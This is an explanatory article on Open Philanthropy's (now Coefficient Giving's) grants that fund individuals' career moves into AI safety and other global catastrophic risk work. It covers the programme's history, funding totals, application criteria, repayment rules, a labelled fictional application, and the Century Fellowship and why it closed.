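# Open Philanthropy's career development and transition grants to individuals entering AI safety

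## The grants, the funder and how the programme grew

Career development and transition funding is a grant programme for individuals who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, which are dangers of severe worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has run the programme since 2020. The awards, or "career grants", pay for a period of preparation, such as a degree, an internship, some months of study or a job search.

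Coefficient Giving's programme page, *Career development and transition funding*, gives examples of people it would support. One is a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Another is a management consultant who takes three months to explore options and apply for jobs. A professor might take a year's sabbatical to find a way into AI safety, and a computational biologist might spend four months learning about DNA synthesis screening. The programme covers biosecurity and other catastrophic risks as well as AI, so dollar figures for it are almost never for AI safety alone.

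A few terms recur in arguments about these grants. *Career capital* is the stock of skills, credentials, contacts and savings that improves a person's later options, and *upskilling* is studying or practising to gain the skills a new job requires. People who want to enter the field can also try *independent research*, without an employer, supervisor or host programme, or apply for a *mentored fellowship*, a fixed-term programme that provides a stipend, a research supervisor and usually a workplace. The *counterfactual effect* of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a recipient would have made the same career move using their own savings, the counterfactual effect is small, even if their career goes well.

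Like Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has provided such money. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's donors. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds, which runs it, is launching a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

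### The funder and its main donor

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures remained separate and is still the main source of the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post by a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, describes Good Ventures as "our primary funding partner". Open Philanthropy's grant announcements use the word "recommended" because the staff investigate grants and advise a donor, which for most of the organisation's history has been Good Ventures. Many awards therefore have a public page from each organisation, and the two pages do not always give the same amount.

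Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and it wanted more donors. It had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than double that so far in 2025, according to its press release of the same day. The mission stayed the same, but the old programme areas became funds that outside donors can pay into. Support for career changes now falls under *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds.

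### Why pay for careers at all

Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team makes the grants. *Capacity building* means spending to increase the number and ability of people working on a problem. The team was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", which reflects its origins in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the very long-run future deserves great weight in deciding how to do that. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the team described its main task as finding and supporting people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees".

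Money for research or policy work achieves little if hardly anyone can do it, and Coefficient Giving believes that relatively few people study these risks or work full-time to prevent them. A grant covering a few months of living costs may bring in someone who then works on the problem for years, paid by another employer.

In a 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving calls capacity building "extremely leveraged" and credits its capacity-building team's earlier work with much of what its whole catastrophic-risk division has achieved. Coefficient Giving was recruiting for that team, among others. The claim also covers everything the team has funded, including organisations, events and courses, so it is not evidence about grants to individuals in particular.

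### From scholarships to a general programme

Open Philanthropy funded people's training before it had a career programme. The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised up to five years of support, with a $40,000 annual stipend on top of tuition and fees. Open Philanthropy chose four students from 397 applicants for the 2021 class. The largest class, in 2022, had eleven students (Good Ventures, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). The amounts Open Philanthropy published for the five classes from 2018 to 2022 total about $8.7 million for 40 students.

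The fellowship picked established academic talent in one discipline. Open Philanthropy lists a looser kind of award under 2019, worth about $547,800 and headed *Global Catastrophic Risks Scholarships*. Despite the plural, all of it went to one person, Ethan Alley, chiefly for tuition, healthcare and living costs over a four-year PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The total includes funding that Open Philanthropy added in January 2022 for self-study and pandemic preparedness projects. Alley's field was probably not AI safety.

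Open Philanthropy held a funding round for AI alone in March 2020. Its *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records $593,540 in flexible support for people pursuing or exploring careers in AI policy. The general programme followed that summer. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki entry on the funder, dates the programme's first page to August 31, 2020. The two are a little hard to separate in hindsight. Coefficient Giving now presents an early 2020 award to Cecil Abungu, who was moving from constitutional law to AI governance, as a grant from the career programme, although the programme did not yet have a public page. The award probably came from the AI policy round, though Coefficient Giving does not name that round.

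Open Philanthropy's new programme, *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future* (2020), offered money primarily for graduate study, but also for other one-off ways of building career capital. Open Philanthropy used "improving the long-term future" to mean affecting the path of civilisation over millions of years or longer, including by preventing human extinction. People heading for biosecurity had a separate scholarship. When Open Philanthropy later reopened applications, this time on a rolling basis, it still reserved the early-career money for those who did not qualify for the biosecurity scholarship.

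Two rounds have their own entries in Open Philanthropy's grants database, both titled *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. The February 2021 round was about $1.77 million over two years, and the February 2022 round was about $4.83 million over two years, 2.7 times as much. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also began taking applications for the Century Fellowship, a separate two-year award for a few early-career people. It closed to applicants in September 2023.

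In late 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the early-career programme its present name and form, dropping "early-career" from the title and explicitly opening it to people later in their careers. The description now listed unpaid internships, independent study, periods of career exploration, postdocs, professional certificates and online courses alongside graduate degrees. Open Philanthropy also merged the biosecurity scholarship into the programme and changed its stated purpose to put reducing global catastrophic risks ahead of improving the long-term future.

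The programme changed less in practice than its new name suggests. Open Philanthropy explained that it had originally intended to fund graduate study but had already been funding a wide range of other proposals, so the longer list of activities mostly updated the page to match what the staff were doing. It also expected graduate study to remain a large fraction of the grants. The merger with the biosecurity scholarship mattered more for anyone tracking the funding, because it combined two sets of grants that Open Philanthropy had previously reported separately.

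The programme remains open. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would review applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, but would make the final decisions itself.

### How much money

The latest public total appears to be $7,486,651, which Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives for 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had reported a total of $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024. The difference of about $760,000 is presumably money for the first part of 2025, but it may also include late additions or corrections to earlier years.

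The published totals are often corrected. Open Philanthropy labels them as estimates because, when it announces support for a degree that has yet to start, it does not know the second-year tuition or future exchange rates. The 2022 total is $4,877,344 on an April 2024 copy of Open Philanthropy's page, $4,830,145 on a later copy, and $4,783,000 on Good Ventures' page for the same awards. The spread of about 2 percent changes no conclusion, but the last few digits of any of these sums are not meaningful.

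Possible overlap between the figures is a much bigger problem. The cumulative total starts in 2022, and neither funder has made clear whether it includes the big round from February 2022. If it does, the 2021 round plus the cumulative total comes to about $9.3 million for the whole programme through mid-2025, compared with about $14.1 million if it doesn't. The separate database entries are some reason to think the awards are separate, since a funder would not normally enter the same grant twice, but that is an inference from bookkeeping habits and doesn't establish the higher figure.

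Whether the cumulative total includes the 2022 round also determines what sort of growth the programme had. If it does, all the other career grants from 2022 to mid-2025 came to only about $2.7 million, and the programme widened its scope in 2023 while spending far less than it had in its largest round. If it does not, the programme spent about $2.1 million a year on average, which is steadier but still does not suggest rapid growth. More activities and more people clearly became eligible, but the published figures do not show a comparable increase in spending.

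There is no published total for the career programme's AI safety grants alone. The AI policy round of March 2020 and the AI Fellowship were only for AI, but both are separate from the main series. A little can be subtracted from the overall total for biosecurity, since Open Philanthropy recorded about $986,000 in biosecurity scholarships for 2022 and about $352,000 for 2023, before and around the time of the merger. The same subtraction isn't possible for the years since, when biosecurity applicants have drawn on the same programme. Even the early rounds were not purely for AI, because "improving the long-term future" could cover law school, a policy degree or a doctorate in history.

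The career-grant totals also don't include the number of recipients. The database lists each round as a single item, so readers can't calculate an average award or tell whether a round funded a few expensive PhDs or many three-month stipends. By contrast, the AI Fellowship's class sizes are on record, which puts its average at roughly $218,000 per student over five years.

Career grants are a small share of the capacity-building team's grantmaking. By Open Philanthropy's count, the team had made more than 1,310 grants worth at least $500 million by July 2025. The $7.49 million in career grants is about 1.5 percent of that. The periods differ, since only the career total starts in 2022, but even the higher estimate of $14.1 million would be under 3 percent.

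The programme looks larger when compared with other funders of individuals. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $3 million in 2025, which is the same order of magnitude as the career programme's yearly average. That figure is a best guess, as the fund has not published a payout report in a long time. Coefficient Giving's other AI spending has meanwhile grown much larger. Its staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, and career grants at their 2022 to 2025 pace would equal about 0.2 percent of that.

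## The funder's approach: short grants for a planned career step

Career grants pay for one step at a time. An applicant proposes an activity with an end date and explains how it would help them move into work that reduces catastrophic risk. Staff at Coefficient Giving judge whether the applicant is capable enough, whether the plan makes sense and whether the money would make a difference. Approval does not commit the donor to funding the career that may follow.

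This approach is appealing because mistakes are fairly cheap. If a recipient studies machine learning for six months and then goes back to their old job, the funder loses six months of living costs. Coefficient Giving can afford quite a few such failures if some other recipients stay in the field. But its staff need to be able to tell from a short form which people and which steps are worth funding.

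### What the money can pay for

The eligible activities all build career capital, and employers would not normally pay for most of them. Coefficient Giving's examples include a final-year undergraduate who wants a master's or PhD in machine learning, and a software engineer who needs three months to earn information security certificates. Someone else might take an unpaid internship at a biosecurity think tank, or go to law school and then into government. A senior engineer could leave an AI company and spend six months working out what to do about AI risk.

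Open Philanthropy still listed journalism school among its examples in September 2025, but it no longer does. The examples have never been exhaustive, so the omission may not be significant.

The grants each have a fixed purpose, but the steps they fund vary a lot in length. Robi Rahman received a grant for four months of part-time self-study and internships while finishing a master's in data science. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, received one for a master's at University College London and a summer of study to prepare for it. Coefficient Giving also funds doctorates, which take years longer.

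BlueDot Impact, the partner in the 2026 joint review, sets narrower terms for its own grants. Its *Career Transition Grants* are for people working full-time on a career change. They range from $20,000 to $200,000 and generally exclude master's degrees and PhDs, which BlueDot doesn't consider the most direct route for most people. BlueDot has made 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million in total, or about $63,000 on average. A prospective doctoral student could therefore be a natural candidate for Open Philanthropy's funding but ineligible for BlueDot's.

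Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country, although Open Philanthropy used to warn that local law might force it to decline an award. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India.

### From form to decision

People can apply at any time. They submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, an approximate budget of up to half a page, a CV of up to two pages, any university transcripts, and answers to a few more questions on the form. Both word limits were 500 in September 2025.

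People seeking funding for a degree or internship often don't know yet who will accept them, so they can list several similar programmes in one application, for instance law schools and public policy master's degrees that would all lead to government work. Someone choosing between policy school and a PhD in history has to submit two funding applications, since the two lead to different careers and need different arguments.

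Staff may then ask for more information, show the application to outside advisers, or hold a brief video interview. They aim to finish within six weeks, may go faster for an applicant with a deadline, and plan to reply to every applicant.

Staff compare each application with a general funding bar, the standard a grant must meet to be worth the money, and intend to fund everyone who meets it, with no quota. A strong applicant should therefore be at no disadvantage for applying in a busy month. However, staff use their judgement to set the bar, and applicants cannot see where it is or whether it has moved.

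Open Philanthropy has usually made open applications the exception. Around 2023, it expected to find most of its grantees itself and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. A staff member would talk to the potential grantee, request documents, speak to other people and write up the case for colleagues, investigating larger grants more deeply. Career grants were one of several programmes that strangers could apply to, and some of those applicants may get a decision without speaking to anyone.

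### What staff look for

Coefficient Giving particularly wants people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about catastrophic risk or the long-term future. It doesn't list what would prove this. Finishing a course is some evidence, and a written criticism of a published safety argument is better, because it is hard to write without understanding the argument. Calling AI the most important issue of our time is poor evidence, because anyone can do it. The funder presumably cares about this because people who choose their own next step need to know enough about the problem to choose well.

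Applicants also need skills that could let them make a substantial contribution. CVs and transcripts are most useful for judging those skills when the new field resembles the old one. A mathematician's grades are evidence of their ability to do theoretical research, but a management consultant's record is only indirect evidence of their ability to work on AI policy, so staff have to guess how well their skills would transfer.

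The plan partly serves to show how the applicant thinks. Coefficient Giving accepts plans that are "uncertain or even unlikely to work out", but it wants applicants to have thought them through critically and in reasonable detail. They have to explain how the activity would help them into a career and how someone in that career could reduce the risk. Applicants can easily neglect the second explanation. A certificate in information security plausibly leads to a security job, but most security jobs have little to do with catastrophic risk. The software engineer therefore has to say what they would protect and why it matters. For example, they might help stop thieves from copying an advanced AI model.

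Recipients can drop the plan if something better turns up. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology start-up, received a grant for three to six months and planned to work through introductory AI safety projects. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then offered him an internship, and Coefficient Giving supported the switch. He is one of four recipients the funder chose to profile, so his case is evidence that staff allow such changes but not of how often they work out.

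Coefficient Giving also requires that the money make a difference, meaning that the applicant can't find enough funding elsewhere or can only find it with significant restrictions. Staff may turn down promising applicants who already have equivalent support.

A PhD student with a stipend can still qualify. Many universities pay doctoral students partly for teaching, which can leave little time for research on AI risk, and some stipends come from a supervisor's grant for an unrelated project. Coefficient Giving lists both teaching requirements and limits on research focus as examples of restrictions that would justify a grant. By default, however, recipients can't hold two awards for the same expenses, so a student should not expect to collect both incomes.

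The funding criterion concerns only other funders, so an applicant who would retrain on their own savings anyway could still appear to qualify, even though the grant would have little counterfactual effect. BlueDot requires applicants to explain what the money would change, such as how soon they could start or how ambitious a path they could take, but they don't have to show that they could never change careers without a grant. This requirement addresses the counterfactual effect more directly, though it still relies on answers from people who want the money.

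### If the recipient's circumstances change

Recipients must tell Coefficient Giving about any other income or funding they receive during the grant period, including wages, and students must also report changes to their enrolment. Staff may then change the amount or length of the grant. Open Philanthropy had a detailed policy on this in July 2025, which Coefficient Giving may have revised since. Its rules are defaults, and staff can make exceptions.

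Outside degree programmes, what happens to the grant depends on the opportunity the recipient takes up. A recipient who starts a full-time job returns a share of the grant proportional to the time left. Someone who joins a paid bootcamp or research mentorship programme pauses the grant and finishes the remaining months afterwards, with no extra money. Part-time work extends the grant by a week for every 40 hours worked. Pauses and extensions can add up to six months in total, or longer in exceptional cases.

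Open Philanthropy gives the example of a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study. The recipient takes a job for 20 hours a week during the last two months, and so misses about one month's worth of study. They can either carry on for a seventh month or return $5,000.

Students who finish or leave a degree early also return a proportional share, as far as the university allows. Those who withdraw temporarily or switch to part-time study normally receive the same total, spread over a longer period. If the longer degree costs more, they have to request the extra money separately and may not get it. Students must also report any other award above $1,000 for tuition or living costs, including pay for teaching and research assistantships.

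Under these rules, a career grant essentially pays for time. Recipients return money if they spend fewer hours on the grant than they promised, but the policy has no penalty for poor results. That suits exploration, where a recipient may usefully learn that the field is not for them. But someone who works without clear direction for six months can probably keep the whole grant. BlueDot guards against this with weekly progress updates, regular check-ins and a short report at the end.

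### An invented application

The following applicant and her figures are fictional. She has just finished a PhD in physics and asks for six months of funding to study machine learning and try interpretability projects. She will spend the first two months on a machine learning curriculum. In months three to five, she will try to reproduce a published interpretability result on a small open model, then test whether it holds for another model. She will spend the last month writing up the work and applying for jobs. If she can't reproduce the result by the end of month four, she will stop and apply for engineering jobs at safety organisations instead.

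| Item | Cost for six months |
|---|---|
| Rent and bills | $9,000 |
| Food, transport and other living costs | $6,000 |
| Health insurance | $2,700 |
| Desk in a shared office | $1,800 |
| Cloud computing | $1,500 |
| One conference | $1,200 |
| Money set aside for tax | $4,800 |
| Total | $27,000 |

The budget is $4,500 a month. She has taken an introductory AI safety course and written a blog post disputing the conclusions of an interpretability paper, which is decent evidence of engagement. Her aptitude is harder to judge, because good physicists don't all become good machine learning researchers. Her transcript is good evidence that she can handle the mathematics, and her thesis involved a lot of programming, but she has never trained a neural network.

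Her plan includes a plausible route to a job and a point at which she would give up. Her explanation of how the job would reduce risk is weaker. She could argue that developers may be unable to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is safe, that tools for examining its internal workings might help, and that safety teams need more people to build and test those tools. Writing only that interpretability helps people understand AI would not be enough. A reviewer could disagree with her about interpretability and still conclude that she had thought it through.

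If her other funding option were a physics postdoc, it wouldn't count against her on a natural reading of the criteria, because it would pay her to do physics, not to change fields. A place on a paid AI safety fellowship covering the same six months probably would. It is unclear from the published criteria whether $40,000 in savings would count against her.

Suppose she gets the grant, and a safety organisation offers her a full-time job in month three. If she starts at the end of that month, half the grant period remains, so by default she returns half the grant, or $13,500. Starting a month later would reduce this to $9,000. The amount depends on the time remaining rather than on what she has spent, so if she had already paid for the conference and six months of office space, she would have to ask for an exception. The rule slightly weakens her incentive to find work early, but her new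 salary would probably more than cover the repayment.

If she took a three-month paid fellowship, she would pause the grant, then use the remaining money for her last three months of study. If she instead took a job for 20 hours a week in months four to six, she would fall about six and a half weeks behind. She could make up the time afterwards or return $6,750.

### The people Open Philanthropy wanted in 2023

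The general criteria offer little guidance about which skills a field lacks. AI governance is the work of shaping how governments and companies control AI. For this field, Julian Hazell's *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (2023), a post on Open Philanthropy's blog, describes twelve kinds of people he wanted to see apply. He based the list partly on conversations with governance experts about the people they needed.

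Some of the profiles were technical. Hazell wanted hardware engineers from companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and Google who could work on reducing AI risk through chips and other hardware. He also hoped for machine learning researchers interested in evaluations and threat assessments, and information security specialists who could protect advanced systems from theft.

Other profiles from government and law included policy professionals with years of experience in Washington, ideally with both parties, and national security experts who knew about treaties. Hazell also listed lawyers with a background in technology, antitrust or liability, and specialists in setting technical standards. He was keen on good managers with more than ten years' professional experience who would move into policy in the US, UK or EU. The remaining profiles were an academic who could found a governance institute at a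 leading university, a biologist with a background in biosecurity policy, a growth economist, and a strong writer suited to journalism.

Eleven of the twelve profiles describe people who already have a profession, and only the writer could easily be starting out. This fits Open Philanthropy's decision, around the same time, to drop "early-career" from the programme's name. It fits the grants less well, because a policy adviser with years of experience in Washington may need a job offer more than three months of study. Hazell seems to have anticipated this, as he also linked to a short form for people who matched a profile but didn't think the programme was right for them.

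Hazell stressed that his list covered only a few of the people he would be excited to fund, and it is now almost three years old. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was searching more urgently for people to found organisations, especially among staff at the leading AI companies. Just 12 days after the first conversation, it had approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. The physicist in the example, who wants $27,000, might wait more than three times as long for approval.

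The funder is also planning for the possibility that very little time remains before AI surpasses people, which weakens the case for slow preparation. Claire Zabel, who leads this work at Coefficient Giving, has pointed out that if a career change takes three months, a year leaves nine months of useful work. Rodriguez reports her argument in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, an appeal to change careers from 80,000 Hours, an advice organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. If only a year remained, the physicist could wait six weeks for a decision, study for six months and have about four and a half months left to find a job and do it, but could not finish a PhD. The time limit matters much less to anyone who expects AI to take decades to surpass people, and Coefficient Giving still offers to fund PhDs.

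### How much 500 words can reveal

The proposal and personal statement together can be at most 500 words. That is enough to name a specific role and explain the reasoning behind it, and an applicant who can't do so probably hasn't thought hard about the plan. CVs and transcripts add facts that staff can check.

A page of prose is poor evidence of whether someone works well alone, which matters a great deal for six months of self-directed study. Staff will also struggle to tell whether an applicant has considered the main objections to their plan, since even one who has may leave them out for lack of space. Language models can now write a competent 250-word plan for anyone, so good prose is weaker evidence than it was when the programme began.

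Samples of work would help with some of this. According to Rodriguez, AI safety organisations look for writing and side projects when they hire. BlueDot asks applicants for work samples, milestones and evidence that they have already begun to move into the field, and its application takes about 45 minutes. Coefficient Giving's list of required materials includes none of these, although applicants can mention projects in their CVs and the form's extra questions may cover some of the same information. Without such evidence, staff may have to rely more on interviews, advisers and references.

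Coefficient Giving still has good reasons to keep the form short. Long applications put off busy people, probably including most of those on Hazell's list, and take up the time of grantmakers, whom it is struggling to hire fast enough. For a $27,000 grant, a few more hours of staff time on every application, including the unsuccessful ones, could cost more than the mistakes it prevented. This argument is much weaker for a doctorate, which can cost many times as much, yet Coefficient Giving sets the same two 250-word limits for both.

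## The Century Fellowship and the case for funding a person rather than a plan

A funder that learns little from a 250-word plan can ask for a better one, or it can rely less on plans, look for unusually promising people, and give them enough money and time to work out what to do. Open Philanthropy tried the second approach with the Century Fellowship, which took applications in 2022 and 2023.

People entering a field write their plans when they know least about it, so those plans deserve some suspicion. A physicist who has never trained a neural network can hardly predict what she will want to study in a year. Career grants let recipients change direction, but a short grant leaves little time to do so. If she realises in month four of a six-month grant that her research idea was wrong, she has two months to find another, test it and apply for jobs. She may well carry on with the bad idea,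 since it at least gives her something to show employers.

Unusual ideas also tend to look weak in a proposal. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with the case of Mario Capecchi, a University of Utah scientist who asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, but they thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance and advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. One famous success is weak evidence, because few people tell the stories of scientists who ignored their reviewers and failed. Capecchi also had two respectable projects to help him win the money, whereas a first-time applicant may have only the unusual idea.

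Young people also have little to show funders. The EA Forum essay *from a grants economy to a gifts economy* argues that grants go to people who already think of themselves as researchers, have written a proposal and look fundable. That is fine if money is all the field lacks, but it works badly if a funder wants to discover who could do the work, because many of those people will never apply. The essay recommends gifts instead.

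### How unconditional should the money be?

The boldest advice to grantmakers is to fund any young safety researcher who has an idea, without asking questions. Its supporters think that thousands of young researchers have decent ideas but no way to prove it, and that they would get far less done at a large non-profit. They also think delay is harmful. Someone with no chance of a grant at 18 may have a fair chance at 25 and an excellent CV at 35, but by then they may be less sharp, and it may be too late to influence advanced AI.

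The claim about age is doubtful. Newton invented calculus at about 24, Einstein published his 1905 papers at 26 and Cantor founded set theory at 29, so 25 doesn't look late. A defender can answer that Einstein started studying physics at 17 or 18, and that AI safety has no equivalent of a physics degree. On this view the money buys an early start, and the funder shouldn't expect results for at least four years. That is more plausible, but an 18-year-old could also spend those four years on a mathematics or computer science degree, which would teach them much that is useful in AI safety and would still be valuable if they lost interest in the field.

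Coefficient Giving could probably afford a programme like this. Paying 2,000 people $50,000 each would cost $100 million, about a tenth of what its staff expect Good Ventures to give for AI in 2026. Growth in the number of applicants would be a harder problem. Once people knew that a funder asked no questions, some would apply just for the money, and the funder would have no way to tell them apart from the rest. Critics add that funders have already backed many newcomers, who have produced little research.

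A narrower proposal would keep the freedom but have experienced researchers choose the recipients. Each established researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might name five people, who would each get at least two years of funding with few required outputs. The researchers would judge them on how their thinking developed over a year or more of occasional mentorship, and could extend the funding on the same basis.

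Under this proposal, a good criticism would count as much as a new idea. When a problem has many possible solutions and nobody knows which will work, an argument that rules out half of them may be worth more than another guess. Supporters also want funders to ask openly for work that doesn't fit any established approach. Newcomers who go straight for novelty risk losing a lot of time on ideas that violate constraints earlier researchers already found.

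The narrower proposal works much better when records are missing. A mentor who has watched someone revise their views for a year knows things no application form could show. But the newcomer first has to find a mentor, and senior researchers have limited time. They may also prefer people who think as they do, which would make unusual ideas harder to find.

### The terms of the Century Fellowship

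According to Open Philanthropy's programme page, *The Century Fellowship*, fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years. They also got $10,000 a year for personal development and productivity, travel money for conferences and, in the US, $14,050 a year for health insurance. Excluding travel, a fellow in the US would have received at least $248,100 over the two years.

Open Philanthropy also offered fellows seed funding to start a company or non-profit, including pay for up to five full-time collaborators. Fellows could get legal and tax advice, and quicker decisions on further funding for promising projects. Those supporting university student groups in relevant areas automatically received another $100,000 a year for group expenses. The fellowship didn't cover tuition, so a prospective doctoral student was better off with a career grant.

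Staff used four selection criteria:

- **Career stage:** applicants should be early in their careers or have recently changed direction, and stand to gain from extra support and flexibility.
- **Commitment:** they should want to focus their careers on problems that affect the long-term future.
- **Aptitude:** they should show strong signs of having the skills for the kind of work they were considering.
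- **Ambition:** they should aim to have a large effect on the world and plan accordingly.

Staff gave more weight to the candidate than to the plan, and they expected plans to change a lot. An applicant could simply say she wanted to help reduce risks from AI and list some things she might look into. Examples of what a fellow might do ranged from technical research on deep learning to setting up a publishing company.

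A vague plan was acceptable, but applicants still had to show aptitude through past accomplishments or "an exceptional application", and the form asked for references. A talented person whom nobody in the field had met could struggle. Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy, posting as abergal, wrote on the EA Forum in August 2022 that staff generally consulted references or advisers and relied heavily on their assessments, especially in fields the staff knew less well. She also said that the fellowship had a much higher bar than grants for specific projects.

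Fellows could take a job, but Open Philanthropy would then only top up their pay to $100,000, so a fellow with a $70,000 salary would receive $30,000. By contrast, someone on a career grant who starts a full-time job has to return the unused part of the grant by default.

Fellows who lost interest in the programme's goals could leave at any time and keep three months' extra pay. A fellow on $100,000 a year who left after five months would keep eight months' pay, or $66,667, and return $33,333. However, Open Philanthropy seems to have worded the formula backwards. It gave the amount to return as the yearly funding multiplied by (months worked + 3)/12, but its explanation that it would pay for three additional months implies that fellows would keep this amount.

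| Months worked that year | Fellow keeps, according to the explanation | Fellow keeps, according to the formula as worded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,333 | $66,667 |
| 5 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| 9 | $100,000 | $0 |

Read sensibly, the rule made it easy for fellows to admit that the work was a bad fit. A fellow who decided this after five months could leave and live on the fellowship for three more months while looking for something else. The literal wording would have fellows keep less funding the longer they worked, which can't have been the intention.

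### The 2022 fellows

Open Philanthropy named eight fellows for 2022. One of them, Ashley Lin, co-founded the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer programme for high-school students, and Atlas paid for her award. Open Philanthropy also funded Atlas, including with a $2 million grant, so some of Lin's money may have come from Open Philanthropy indirectly. The other seven awards came to $1,889,027 over two years, or about $270,000 each. That is only about $22,000 more than the basic package for a fellow in the US, so the total probably doesn't include much seed money.

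Good Ventures lists a lower total, $1,630,927, and names only four fellows. The $258,100 difference is close to the cost of one fellow, so one total may include an award the other leaves out, but neither funder explains the difference.

Five of the eight fellows mainly wanted to find, teach or organise other people. Julia Karbing was starting the AI Safety Hub to build the AI safety movement. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was working on university programmes, and Olivia Jimenez had run alignment workshops and started a $25,000 research contest. Isaac Dunn planned to help build a movement concerned with humanity's future, and Lin was running talent-search and training projects focused on India and China. The other three, Hjalmar Wijk, Joshua Clymer and Jack Ryan, leaned towards technical work or research. Most of the eight had links to Oxford, Stanford or Columbia.

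The mix fits the funder's aims. When Bergal and Zabel announced the fellowship, they hoped it would make community building a more attractive career and let promising people explore ambitious projects with some financial security. Zabel worried that generous pay could attract people who didn't share the funder's goals, particularly to group organising, where results are hard to measure. But she had also heard many stories of promising people put off by low pay. These are reasonable grounds for paying good organisers well, but they have little to do with the argument that strange research ideas need unrestricted funding. A cohort with so few researchers couldn't test that argument properly.

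Clymer's career comes closest to demonstrating the idea. He took leave from a mathematics degree with a loose plan to do research with mentors, understand AI safety better and then decide what to do. METR's *Josh Clymer* records that he was a project manager at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and later worked at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. There he studied scenarios in which AI could cause catastrophic harm. MATS's *Joshua Clymer*, his profile on the site of a mentored AI safety fellowship, lists him as a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. He specialises in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, and testimony at a Senate hearing cited his paper on them.

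That is a good outcome for someone who hadn't finished his degree, and a funder that insisted on a detailed plan might have turned him down. But Clymer wanted mentors from the start and went on to work for established organisations, so his career supports supervision at least as much as it supports letting people work unsupervised.

Wijk gave up a doctorate in computer science to work at METR, where he led threat modelling. He had already been a fellow at two research institutes, so METR might well have hired him without the fellowship. Two careers are too few to judge the whole cohort by, and such a selective programme would have some successful fellows even if the money changed nothing.

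Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a list of fellows for 2023.

### Why Open Philanthropy closed it

The staff had come to think that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, made more sense "in almost all cases", so they considered a separate programme for the few exceptions an inefficient use of their time. Open Philanthropy attributed the decision mainly to this rather than to recent changes in the funding landscape. It still thought grants to early-career people could do a lot of good, and it did not rule out reviving the fellowship.

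The closure counts against long, flexible awards because the people who closed the programme had designed it, read the applications and presumably followed the fellows' work. But they can't have known how the full two years would turn out, since the 2022 fellows were still partway through. In 2022 Bergal expected a colleague to review the programme after it had run for longer, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a review.

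The stated reason could also reflect quite different experiences. Fellows with too much freedom may have drifted, which would be a serious problem for the whole approach. Or most good applicants may have already known roughly what they wanted to do, so a grant for that activity would serve them just as well and cost less. Bergal's account somewhat supports the second explanation. Staff asked applicants whether they would accept a separate grant for their project if they didn't get the fellowship, and had already funded many people that way.

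Cost would have pushed staff in the same direction. One fellow cost about $270,000, as much as ten of the $27,000 grants in the physicist example. A fellow would have to be exceptional, or benefit enormously from the second year, for the fellowship to be worth more than funding ten people to try out a new career.

The fellowship's closure is weaker evidence about the narrower two-year proposal. Grantmakers selected the Century fellows with help from advisers, while under the proposal, experienced researchers would choose people they had mentored. Open Philanthropy offered fellows advice and contacts but didn't require a year of mentorship before or during the award.

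### Evidence from biomedical research

There is better evidence on long, flexible funding for established scientists. Azoulay and colleagues studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation that funds biomedical researchers in the US and describes its policy as "people, not projects". Its investigators can change topics freely. Appointments usually last five years, the first review is lenient, and leading scientists give detailed feedback. If HHMI ends an appointment, it pays for two more years while the investigator looks for other funding. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project, typically for three years, and the NIH is much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

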